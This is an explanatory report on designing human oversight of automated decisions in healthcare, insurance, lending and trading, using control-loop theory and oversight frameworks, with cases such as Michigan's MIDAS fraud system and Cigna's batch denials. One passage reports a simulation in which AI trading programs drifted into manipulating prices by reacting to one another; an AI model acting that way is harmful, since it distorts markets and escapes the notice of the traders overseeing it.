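# Designing human oversight of automated decisions in medicine and finance

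## Automated decisions in medicine and finance, and the people who check them

An automated decision is an outcome for a person or a transaction that software produces or largely determines, such as a refused loan or a denied insurance claim. Hospitals, health insurers, banks and trading firms make many such decisions and employ people to catch the software's errors. Reviewer is the general term for anyone assigned to check, change or stop automated decisions, including radiologists, claims examiners, loan officers, fraud investigators and traders. An override occurs when a reviewer replaces the system's output with a different decision.

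Human oversight covers which cases reach the reviewer, when they arrive, what information comes with them, and how much power the reviewer has to change the result. Automated decisions differ considerably in who sees the output and in the consequences of a mistake, and much of the oversight design follows from those differences.

### The decisions at issue

Breast cancer screening is a common example from diagnostic imaging. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) describe software that scans mammograms and flags likely abnormalities, and a radiologist who reviews the image, considers the patient's history and decides whether to recommend further tests. If both miss a tumour, it keeps growing. A false alarm means a second appointment for a healthy woman, perhaps a biopsy, and some weeks of worry.

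Deterioration alerts come from software that monitors hospital patients' measurements and warns staff when the pattern suggests that a patient is getting worse. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) mentions Duke Health's Sepsis Watch, which looks for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A nurse or doctor sees the alert and can act on it, set it aside or call a senior colleague. Patients can die within hours if their deterioration is missed. Each false alarm takes only a few minutes of a clinician's time, but frequent false alarms leave staff with less attention for the patients in danger.

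In prior authorization, a health insurer decides before treatment whether to pay for it. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the US health-policy research organisation KFF, distinguishes this from claims review, which usually happens after care. Software can compare a request with the patient's records and the insurer's rules, then approve it, recommend a denial or pass it to one of the insurer's nurses or doctors. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, is testing this for certain services in six states, and AI companies run the pilot under contract. Federal officials say that prior authorization helps to reduce fraud and contain costs, but doctors and patients quoted in Tahir's *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) called the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape.

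A wrong approval makes the insurer pay for a useless treatment, but a wrong denial harms the patient. In slides for the American Medical Association, Carroll (2025) cites a survey of patients with denied claims, in which 26% had significant delays in treatment, 24% could not get the recommended care and 24% saw their health decline. Carroll also reports that in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of Medicare, patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of prior-authorization denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded. Out of every 1,000 denials, about 96 were reversed and 883 were never appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some reversals may reflect documents that arrived late, so 81.7% is not the error rate for all denials. The figures also don't separate denials that began with software from those that began with a person.

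In lending, a credit bureau's software turns someone's payment history into a score, an estimate of how likely that person is to repay. The lender's own system then approves the application, refuses it or refers it to a loan officer. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, as Baum and Laux note. The software that makes the decision may therefore be run by a different company from the one that employs the loan officer who checks it. The lender discovers that a score was too high when it loses money, but it doesn't find out when a low score wrongly denies someone a loan, because a refused applicant has no chance to repay.

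Fraud and money-laundering software gives each claim or payment a suspicion score and puts the high ones into an investigator's queue. In a bank, the investigator decides whether to clear the payment, block it or report the customer to the authorities. Missed cases let criminals keep the money, and false alarms can freeze an innocent customer's account. Crootof and colleagues describe how the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency ran such a system, called MIDAS, without an investigator. The software flagged people for fraud and sent them automated questionnaires, often to mailboxes the recipients did not monitor. It then charged them and, if they did not answer, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found an error rate of 93%. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% of the fraud allegations were still wrong, and the comparison overstates the benefit of review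 if the reviewers happened to get easier cases. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every finding of fraud.

Algorithmic trading differs from all of these in speed. The program's output is itself a buy or sell order, and a trader typically watches positions and losses on a screen instead of reading each order. A bad order loses money before anyone can react, and the damage can spread to other firms. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the *Financial Times*, describes a Wharton School simulation of AI programs that traded with one another. Without communicating, the programs could drift into manipulating prices by repeatedly responding to each other's moves. A trader who watches only one firm's program could easily miss this, because each order might look normal on its own.

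### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Many of these systems give each case a score, then use the score to make a decision. The threshold is the score at which the decision changes, for example from "pay" to "investigate". Suppose an insurer runs fraud software on 10,000 claims, 100 of them fraudulent. The base rate, the share of all cases that have the condition in question, is then 1%. The table shows made-up results for two thresholds.

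| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged (true positives) | 90 | 70 |
| Fraudulent claims paid (false negatives) | 10 | 30 |
| Honest claims flagged (false positives) | 495 | 99 |
| Honest claims paid (true negatives) | 9,405 | 9,801 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
| Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | 15% | 41% |

Sensitivity is the share of fraudulent claims that the software flags (90 of 100 at the lower threshold). Specificity is the share of honest claims that it leaves alone (9,405 of 9,900). Crootof and colleagues point out that trying to catch more true cases typically brings in more false ones, and the table shows the same pattern. Lowering the threshold catches 20 more frauds but puts 396 more honest claimants under suspicion, roughly 20 for each additional fraud caught. That might be a very good ratio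 for a sepsis alert, but it would be indefensible for a system that takes money out of people's wages.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because software that flagged nothing would classify 99% of the claims correctly, more than either setting in the table.

The base rate of fraud matters as much to the reviewer as the quality of the software. If 1,000 of the 10,000 claims were fraudulent, the same software at the lower threshold would produce 900 correct flags and 450 false ones, so two thirds of the reviewer's queue would be real fraud, up from 15%. Michigan's 93% error rate is similar to the bottom row of the table, with about 7 in 100 accusations correct. Even software with respectable sensitivity and specificity can have an error rate that high where fraud is rare, so the rate alone does not prove that Michigan's program was crude, but it is reason enough never to treat a flag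 as a finding of fraud.

### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers have long used the phrases human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop loosely to describe the reviewer's position. Baum and Laux replace this spatial metaphor with a causal test of whether a decision would be issued if the reviewer did nothing.

A person is in the loop if the process stops until they act. Their contribution is constitutive, and Baum and Laux compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process can finish without them but they could have prevented or changed the outcome. This role is corrective, and Baum and Laux compare it to a switch. An older scale of automation levels puts the two roles side by side, as though one were only slightly more automated than the other. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto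 it. If the reviewer is away, a payment waits at level 5 but goes through at level 6.

A mandatory sign-off therefore puts a person in the loop, however routine it has become. A doctor who clicks "approve" on every denial without opening the file is a necessary cause of each denial but gives the patient no protection. The causal test determines only whether a person is in the loop. Meaningful intervention depends on further conditions, such as information and authority.

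Baum and Laux also sort corrective roles by time. The names are theirs, and the examples from finance are only illustrations:

- Synchronous: the person can step in before the decision takes effect, like an analyst who watches card payments and can stop one. A batch of decisions that waits overnight for review also belongs here, because what counts is whether the outcome is still open.
- Asynchronous: the person looks afterwards and changes how the system will treat later cases, like an auditor who reads last week's refused loans.
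- Anticipatory: the person sets limits in advance and revises them in the light of experience, like a risk manager who caps the size of any order that a trading program may place.

Only the synchronous reviewer can rescue the case at hand.

The result of the causal test depends on which decision is being tested. Suppose an insurer's software pays approved requests at once and sends every proposed denial to a doctor. The doctor is in the loop for denials, but there may be no one overseeing approvals. Similarly, an intensive-care doctor is on the loop for alerts, which appear without the doctor doing anything, and in the loop for treatment.

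Crootof and colleagues use "human in the loop" differently, to mean any individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. Their definition includes both the analyst with a veto and the doctor whose signature is mandatory, but not the auditor. The causal definition is better suited to design work because it separates the first two roles. The doctor's absence delays a decision, while the analyst's absence lets errors through.

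A reviewer's causal position also doesn't establish how independent their judgement is. The radiologist in Baum and Laux's example could form the same opinion from the image without the software. Their intensive-care doctor, after long use of an early-warning system, has learned to think about risk in the system's terms, and still does so when overriding it. Baum and Laux consider this precarious because oversight requires an assessment at least partly independent of the system.

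### How much insurers and banks automate

Insurance regulators from 16 US states surveyed 93 health insurers between October 2024 and January 2025. Of these insurers, 84% use AI or machine learning, according to *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a staff report from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The survey's definition was broad enough to include generalized linear models, a statistical technique decades older than the current wave of AI.

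*2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reports on the 76 insurers that sell policies to individuals. Of these, 52 use, plan to use or are exploring software to approve prior authorizations, and only 9 to deny them. Actual use is lower: the share in production is 29% for prior authorization, the lowest of ten business areas, compared with 70% for fraud detection. In fraud work, 38 of the insurers reported software that refers suspicious claims, and 29 reported software that decides by itself on claims it classifies as honest. The common arrangement seems to be that software can approve by itself but a person must make any denial. Reviewers then see mostly cases that the software has already marked as doubtful, and wrong approvals go through unchecked.

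The insurers supplied these answers themselves, and other evidence is less reassuring. KFF writes that AI systems can help insurers make coverage decisions "often without any human involvement". It describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of denying claims automatically and in bulk, without evaluating them individually. A settlement set up a fund for the patients. KFF Health News cites reporting by ProPublica and others on algorithms that deny claims rapidly, apparently with little review. In 2025 many insurers pledged that medical professionals would review denials made on clinical grounds.

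British figures cover financial firms in general, not lenders specifically. In surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the share of firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024). *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports 86% for October 2026. In the 2026 survey, 凤凰网 reports, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within a year. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

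The 2024 survey also counted individual uses of AI. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 55% of these uses involved some automated decision-making and about 2% involved fully autonomous decisions. All these percentages are shares of firms or uses, so they don't measure how many loans or payments software decides on its own. One fully autonomous use in a large bank could cover millions of transactions.

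The British firms obtained 53% of their most important AI systems from other companies. Only 24% of the firms claimed a deep understanding of such systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. A reviewer in such a firm may have no colleague who can explain an odd score.

### The jobs a reviewer may have

Regulators and managers often add a person to an automated process without saying what the person is for. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible purposes, and one person may serve several of them.

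The obvious reason to have a person review automated decisions is to correct them. The reviewer may catch plain mistakes, counteract a bias that the software has learned from its data, or adapt a sound general recommendation to unusual circumstances. For example, a risk estimate for an operation may assume that blood transfusions are available, but a Jehovah's Witness will refuse one.

Other purposes of human oversight have little to do with accuracy. A person can justify an outcome by giving reasons that the applicant or patient can accept or contest. Some people believe that leaving a weighty decision about someone to a machine offends human dignity, so they value a person's involvement for its own sake. A person can also bear responsibility for the decision. This is fair if they have the power and time to decide, but unfair if they are a "liability sponge", Elish and Hwang's term (cited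 by Crootof and colleagues) for someone who takes the blame for a result they could not affect. Human involvement can also slow a process down on purpose. For example, regulators could reduce the risks of high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade.

The remaining four purposes are providing resilience by taking over when the system breaks, linking the software and the public, showing visibly that someone has done something about automation, and preserving a job. Crootof and colleagues warn that people defend preserving jobs as a way to correct errors, which hides the alternative of demanding better software.

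A design that serves one purpose of human oversight can defeat another. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who justifies the result needs to understand how the system reached it but doesn't need the power to change it. A "liability sponge", who is there only to take the blame, needs neither. If an insurer wants a responsible name on every denial, one doctor with a fast signing screen can provide it cheaply, but at that speed the doctor has no time to read the records, where the errors are. Human approval for trades is meant to delay them, but the same delay before a sepsis alert reaches the ward could kill a patient. Where the software is more accurate than the reviewer, a hospital or court that keeps the reviewer's power to override it for the sake of dignity accepts some additional errors.

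Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state the purpose of having a person oversee an automated system, or to make the firms that build and use the system state it, because otherwise nobody can judge whether the person is succeeding. A hospital can assess a reviewer whose job is to correct the software by counting the errors the reviewer catches, but that count is useless for assessing a doctor whose job is to explain the software's finding to a family.

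## Mapping the decision system as a control loop that includes people

Once an organisation has stated what its reviewer is for, it can diagram the decision system and check whether someone in that position could do the job. It should do this before choosing a review procedure, because the diagram often shows that the reviewer lacks something no procedure can supply, such as information about how earlier decisions turned out. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations, offers a standard way to draw the diagram.

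### The parts of a control loop

In a control loop, a system measures its results, compares them with a goal and uses the difference to correct itself. With a household thermostat, for example, the controlled process is the heating of the house, the goal is the temperature set on the dial, and the sensor is a thermometer. The thermostat compares the two temperatures and turns the heating up or down to correct the difference.

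In *Cybernetics* (1948), the mathematician Norbert Wiener described feedback in these terms and included people in it. One of his examples is a railway signalman who pulls levers to set distant signals and switches. A switch may have frozen, or snow may have bent a signal arm, so indicators in the signal tower show each device's actual position. Wiener called the signalman a "human link" in the chain of feedback. Without the indicators, the signalman would know only what orders he had given. Similarly, a loan officer who never hears which borrowers repaid knows only which applications he approved.

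Wiener also described two patients with healthy muscles who could not control their movements. One had lost the sensation in his legs and had to watch his feet to walk. The other reached for a cigarette, swung past it, and then swung too far back. The first had a damaged sensor, while the second's corrections were out of proportion to the error. Stronger muscles would not have helped either patient, just as extra training does not help a reviewer whose problem is missing information.

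Automated insulin delivery is literally a control loop. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body to keep their blood glucose down, but too much insulin can make them lose consciousness. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of such a system. The table compares them with the parts of an imaginary lender's system.

| Part | Automated insulin delivery | A lender's credit decisions |
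|---|---|---|
| Controlled process | The patient's blood glucose | Repayment of the lender's loans |
| Goal | Glucose within a target range | Defaults below a set rate |
| Sensor | A glucose monitor worn on the body | Payment records |
| Comparison | An algorithm that also predicts where glucose is heading | A risk team's monthly report |
| Correction | A pump that delivers more or less insulin | A committee's change to the score threshold |
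| Disturbances | Meals, exercise, illness | Job losses, interest rates, forged documents |

The insulin algorithm automatically adjusts the background supply, often while the patient sleeps, but the patient still has to estimate the carbohydrate in each meal and start the mealtime dose. In the lender's loop, people do much of what the algorithm and pump do for the patient, partly through meetings. The committee may postpone its meeting or ignore the report, and a bad loan may take a year to show up in the payment records.

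The lender's payment records, which serve as its sensor, also contain nothing about refused applicants. To find out whether the threshold is too high, the lender would have to approve some people it would normally refuse, or learn how refused applicants repaid other lenders.

The loan officer doesn't appear in the table. An officer who overrides a score changes one decision, long before anyone knows whether the borrower will repay, while the committee's loop governs the lending policy. Unless someone passes the officer's overrides and their results to the committee, the lender can employ a conscientious officer for years and learn nothing from the officer's work.

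### Why "approve" and "reject" are too few

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) sets out what any regulator must be able to do, where a regulator is whatever keeps a system's essential variables within acceptable limits despite disturbances. By Ashby's test, a good regulator keeps any trace of the disturbances out of the result. In a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn, for example, nobody can tell whether it is hot outside. Similarly, an applicant should not be able to tell from a lender's decision that the software misread a payslip.

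Ashby treated regulation as a game played on a table in which each row is a disturbance, each column is a response, and each cell is the resulting outcome. The regulator sees the disturbance and chooses a response. If no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, then *r* disturbances and *c* responses lead to at least *r*/*c* different outcomes, however well the regulator plays. With four disturbances and two responses, at least two outcomes will occur, so if only one is acceptable, some cases must go wrong.

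This is the law of requisite variety: a regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances calling for different responses. Variety here is the number of distinct possibilities, which Ashby usually measured as a logarithm, so that division becomes subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

In bits, the example is 2 − 1 = 1, and one bit corresponds to two outcomes. Ashby admitted that the law is obvious in simple cases. For example, a press photographer whose subjects need twenty different combinations of exposure and distance must have a camera with at least twenty settings.

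This is less obvious to people who design review screens. Suppose a lender's software refers a £10,000 loan application to an officer whose screen has two buttons.

| What is true of the application | Result of "approve" | Result of "reject" | Response that would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant cannot afford any loan | Bad | Good | Reject |
| The applicant can afford the loan, but the score includes someone else's debt | Good | Bad | Approve |
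| The applicant can afford £6,000 | Bad | Bad | Offer a smaller loan |
| A payslip is missing, so the income is unknown | A guess | A guess | Ask for the payslip |
| The software is misreading every payslip from one employer | The other files stay wrong | The other files stay wrong | Stop those cases and report the fault |

The officer can handle the first two rows. In the other three, neither button gives a good result, and more training or a longer look at the file won't change that. The *r*/*c* formula doesn't apply exactly, because the same result appears more than once in a column. Ashby also covered rows with no winning outcome, where the regulator loses every time. Even in the second row, approval fixes only this loan decision, and someone else's debt stays on the applicant's credit file until somebody has it removed.

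The officer needs enough buttons and also needs to know which row applies. Under a second form of Ashby's law, a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. An officer who has five buttons but sees only a score has no basis for choosing among them.

Insulin users are better equipped. Gaube and colleagues list five things they can do: accept the system's recommendation, override it with a manual dose, set a temporary target, check their glucose with a finger-prick test, or switch the automation off. Each suits a different problem. For example, lying on the sensor can produce a falsely low reading, which a finger-prick test reveals without any change to the dose. Users can also feel shaky or sweaty when their glucose is low, which gives them evidence independent of the device. If they could only accept the recommendation or switch the automation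 off, they would have to do one or the other whenever they doubted a reading.

Another way to cope with many disturbances is to make them matter less. Ashby contrasts a fencer, who must answer each thrust with the right parry, with a tortoise, whose shell blunts most attacks alike. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* accounts for this buffering by subtracting a further constant from the right-hand side of the formula. A lender that caps the size of first loans limits its losses from forged payslips, bad scores and unforeseen errors, but the cap does not help people who are wrongly refused.

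### The regulator as a model

A reviewer with enough information and enough possible responses still has to match each response to the information correctly. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) proved a theorem about this matching. They count regulation as successful when it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same.

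To prove this, suppose the best possible regulator sometimes responds differently to the same state of the system, with different outcomes. It could then use the response that leads to the more common outcome slightly more often, making that outcome more common still. This would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator was not the best possible. All the responses that the best regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Keeping just one of them for each state leaves a rule that assigns one response to each state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system because its actions mirror the system's states.

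Conant and Ashby's theorem does not prove that a reviewer must understand how the software works, though people often quote the paper's title as if it did. A printed list of "if this, do that" instructions would satisfy the theorem. It also covers only the simplest of the best regulators, and Conant and Ashby say that more complicated ones may do equally well without being models.

The theorem's definition of success is a bigger limitation for anyone designing oversight. By that definition, a lender that refuses every applicant is a perfect regulator, because its rule has one response for all states and the outcome is always the same, with an entropy of zero. The theorem concerns consistency, so designers have to get the goal from somewhere else.

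The paper makes two other points that are more useful in practice. The first is that the theorem assumes a stable mix of cases. If the mix changes slowly, the best rule changes with it. A fraud investigator who learned the job on last year's frauds has a model of last year's system, and that model can drift out of date just as the software's can.

The second is the distinction between reacting to errors and reacting to their causes. A cow's brain raises heat production when its blood cools, but nerves in the skin detect cold air first and usually prevent the cooling. Conant and Ashby call regulation by error "demonstrably inferior", because an error must occur before the regulator responds. When insulin users announce a meal before eating it, they tell the system about the cause of a glucose rise that its sensor would detect only later. Similarly, a loan officer who hears that a local factory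 is about to close knows of a likely cause of missed payments months before the first one. This is a good reason to have a person in the loop, provided that the system can accept the information as an input.

### Adding the people who oversee the system

Gaube and colleagues place the people who do the work and the people who oversee it in two layers. The task layer contains the task, the AI system, its users and the organisation's working rules. The oversight layer surrounds it and has its own staff, tools and rules. In their radiology example, the task layer includes software that examines head scans for bleeding and a radiologist who makes the diagnosis. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for drift. One person can hold several of these roles. For example, a radiologist who uses the software and corrects its mistakes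 works in both layers.

Oversight itself is a control loop with four steps. The overseer monitors the task layer, assesses the risk against the goals of oversight, decides what to do and intervenes. A radiologist might notice that the software has flagged a harmless calcification as a bleed, judge that the error could lead to needless treatment, decide to override the flag, and change the report. Separating the steps helps locate a failure. If the radiologist noticed the error and judged it correctly but could not change the report, training in spotting errors would not fix the problem.

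The same four steps operate at three levels:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as the radiologist does.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases. If false alarms cluster in one group of patients, a committee can restrict the software to other groups, or have it retrained.
- Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. A regulator can order changes or withdraw approval.

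Real-time oversight resembles what Baum and Laux call synchronous correction, and systemic oversight resembles what they call asynchronous correction. Gaube and colleagues add connections between levels, so that an overseer who finds a problem they cannot fix passes it to a level that can. The loan officer with the misread payslips needs such a connection, because a "report a fault" button enlarges the officer's set of responses only if someone at the systemic level reads the reports and has the power to correct the software. In the insulin example, patients handle moment-to-moment decisions, clinicians review the accumulated data every three months and adjust the settings, and the manufacturer's engineers issue software updates.

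Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and completed it for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example revealed two official overseers, each of whom might have left a problem to the other, which is useful to know before launch. The exercise tested whether people could fill in the template and learn from it, not whether the resulting oversight caught more errors. Gaube and colleagues also warn that merely appointing overseers can create an illusion of control. They add that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI programs interact, so designers may have to set limits before deployment.

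### The Social Responsibility Stack

A completed template shows who watches the system, but the overseers also need to know when to act. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) borrows more from control engineering and attaches numbers to the signals. In the first four of its six layers, designers turn values such as fairness into measurable limits, study whom the system could harm, build safeguards into the software, and give users explanations and ways to override it. In the fifth, auditors track the measurements after launch. In the top layer, a governance board can change the limits, order retraining or restore an earlier version of the software. Basir calls this layer a supervisory controller because it adjusts the loops below it.

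The goal is to keep several measurements within their limits at the same time. In a sample scorecard, the system's predictions for each group may drift from their starting pattern by at most 0.05 on a statistical measure of distance. An "autonomy" score must be at least 0.80, users must rate the explanations at least 4 out of 5, and mental workload must not rise above its starting level. When a measurement crosses its limit, the system or the board should choose the smallest intervention that brings it back. Some interventions, such as passing uncertain cases to a person, can happen immediately, but retraining has to wait for the board.

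Basir's clinical example is software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Auditors find that its performance has worsened for some groups and that staff are relying on it more, which pushes both the fairness and autonomy measures outside their limits. The board authorises a partial return to the earlier version, makes the software withhold more of its uncertain recommendations, and orders retraining with more data on the affected groups.

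Every step in the example has an owner and a trigger, which many real oversight plans lack. The individual measures are less convincing. In the auditing layer, the autonomy score is one minus the share of decisions made without meaningful human review, so a minimum of 0.80 allows up to 200 such decisions in every 1,000. If a hospital counts each click on "accept" as a review, it can report a perfect score even if nobody reads the recommendations. The corrections can also work against each other. Holding back more recommendations gives clinicians more work, which could push their workload over its limit. Restoring the old version helps if the new one caused the problem, but not if the patients have changed.

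Basir's lending example limits how much the false-negative rate, the share of true cases that the software misses, can differ between social groups. In lending, a "miss" could mean refusing a reliable borrower or approving an unreliable one. Either way, the lender can calculate the rate only if it knows how the refused applicants would have behaved, and its sensor does not collect that information.

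Basir describes the mathematics as illustrative and offers no guarantee that a system will stay within its limits. The clinical case is a worked example without hospital data. Basir also expects the arrangement to become "symbolic compliance" in organisations that lack trained auditors and clear ways to escalate problems.

### Who draws the loop, and whose goal it serves

All these diagrams place the designer outside the system. From around 1970, cyberneticians such as Heinz von Foerster and Margaret Mead rejected that view. Their approach, second-order cybernetics, treats the person who describes a system as part of it. A lender's analysts, for example, choose what counts as a default, which complaints to record and where the map ends. Applicants then learn what raises their score and change their behaviour, which changes the system being mapped.

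In 1948, some of Wiener's friends hoped that his methods would bring society under the same control as the physical world, but he thought their hopes "false". He argued that precise science had succeeded where observers had little effect on what they observed, and that in the social sciences they affect it a great deal. His example was a missionary who writes down a language for the first time and turns his own misunderstandings into its permanent rules. A fraud investigator who hastily marks a case "confirmed" can likewise turn a misjudgment into a rule if the software later learns from that label.

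This is a bigger problem for Basir's equations, which assume that someone can estimate how an institution will respond to an intervention, than for a simple map of who knows what and who can change what. The map can show that a sensor is missing without predicting that response. The people who make the map can also reduce their own blind spots by involving others. Gaube and colleagues found that completing their template thoroughly required people with different kinds of expertise, including those who do the task, and Basir's governance layer includes a council that represents affected groups. The organisation usually still decides whom to invite, so these measures reduce the designer's influence but don't remove it.

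A harder objection is that a control loop needs an agreed goal and a way to measure distance from it. Patients and doctors broadly agree on a safe range for blood glucose, and a monitor can measure it. In prior authorization, the insurer, the doctor and the patient may disagree about whether a treatment is necessary, and no instrument can measure necessity. If the insurer alone defines the error, the loop will reduce whatever the insurer measures. If that is spending, the system will treat a reviewer who approves expensive but necessary care as a disturbance to correct.

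One reply is that regulation doesn't require agreement on a single ideal. Ashby's regulator only has to keep each variable within an acceptable range, and people who disagree about a treatment may still agree that the patient should have an answer within days and that someone should read the records first. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, make a similar point about a person and a machine that share a task. Each has its own control loop, and their goals can differ as long as they don't contradict each other on key aims and methods. Schrills and Franke offer the model as a way to think about design and have not yet tested it as a theory. It also doesn't cover the difficult cases, where the goals do contradict each other.

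Basir replies that written limits bring such conflicts into the open, where people can negotiate over them. This seems right, since an insurer that has to write "goal: reduce spending" on a diagram will at least face questions about it. But a governance board that answers only to the insurer is still likely to settle the conflict in the insurer's favour.

A control loop therefore works well for the parts of a decision that people can agree to measure, such as delays, misread documents and differences in treatment between similar patients. For the disputed part, the map needs a route outside the insurer's loop, to someone who does not share the insurer's spending target and can reverse the denial. Appeals provide this route when an independent body hears them. But few denials are appealed, as the Medicare Advantage figures showed, so an insurer that uses appeals as its only sensor for errors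 will miss most of them.

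## What makes a human intervention meaningful

A diagram of a decision system can show that a doctor must sign every denial, but not whether the signature protects the patient, so an organisation also needs a standard for the intervention itself. One influential account focuses on the reviewer, and another on the whole system of people and software.

### Four conditions for the reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms. Their reviewer must meet four conditions:

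- Causal power: the reviewer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the reviewer knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
- Self-control: the reviewer can choose any available course of action and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: the reviewer wants to reduce the risk, and gives due weight to the other interests involved.

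Hypothetical reviewers who each lack only one of these show why all four matter. Suppose a fraud investigator has read the file, knows that a frozen payment is legitimate and wants to release it. Her "release" button only adds a comment, which the bank's software ignores, so the payment stays blocked. She lacks causal power, and Sterz and colleagues call this kind of button a pseudo-option.

A hospital pharmacist is alert and careful, and she can cancel any dose that the software proposes. But her screen doesn't show the patient's kidney test results, and the drug leaves the body through the kidneys. She approves a dangerous dose in good conscience because she lacks epistemic access. Gaube and colleagues break this condition down into whether the information is available (in her case, it isn't), whether the overseer can notice it, and whether the overseer interprets it correctly.

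A trader who sees a program's losses mounting, knows which switch will stop it and wants to press it, but panics and freezes, lacks self-control. More often, people lose self-control gradually, through exhaustion or hours of watching an uneventful screen. They then tend to lose epistemic access too, because their minds wander and they miss the warning. Sterz and colleagues count this as a failure of oversight even if the person is blameless, because a job in which a normal person could not stay attentive is badly designed.

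Finally, a loan officer may have the complete file, full authority and a clear head, but override refusals he knows are right because he earns a commission on every loan he approves. His intentions don't fit the role. Making reviewers answer for their overrides can help, but Sterz and colleagues warn that it can also backfire. A reviewer who must write a report after every override may let a bad decision stand to avoid justifying the change.

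Sterz and colleagues hold that a person who meets all of the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. The loan officer is therefore responsible for his bad loans, but the pharmacist is not responsible for the overdose.

A reviewer can meet each condition to a different degree, and needs to meet each one well enough for the context. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is enough, so designers can use their account to decide what to check, but not to decide whether a reviewer meets each condition well enough.

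### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons, where people worried that a soldier might press a button without understanding what would follow. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a two-part definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If a fact gives those people a good reason to decide differently, the system's behaviour should change accordingly. The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also recognise that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

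A system can pass the tracking test but fail the tracing test. Suppose a bank buys fraud software that blocks payments from stolen cards and lets legitimate ones through, even when a customer is travelling. The software tracks the bank's reasons well. But the engineers who built it have left the supplier, the manager who bought it never understood it, and the investigators who use it see only scores. The system fails on tracing because nobody can properly answer for a wrong block.

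Suppose a credit director writes a rule that refuses every applicant who has moved house within the past year. She understands the rule, knows whom it will hurt and accepts responsibility for it, so the system meets the tracing condition. It fails the tracking condition, however, because it refuses a nurse who moved to take a better-paid job and cannot respond to the reason for the move.

Neither condition requires a person to look at each case, so a well-designed system could be under meaningful human control without a reviewer. Having someone review every case also does not guarantee that control. The account is therefore a useful check on the four conditions, which apply to a person, because a conscientious reviewer could meet them inside a badly conceived system.

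Tracking has the same difficulty as the control loop, because an insurer, a doctor and a patient may disagree about which reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition does not settle such disagreements.

### Cigna's batch denials

The large US health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check claims for some cheap tests and treatments. Software checks whether the diagnosis on the claim is one for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial.

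In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of Cigna based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of review. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50 at a time.

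One Cigna director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had done nothing else for eight hours every weekday, she would have had about ten seconds for each claim. This estimate uses the count in Cigna's spreadsheet, not the disputed average.

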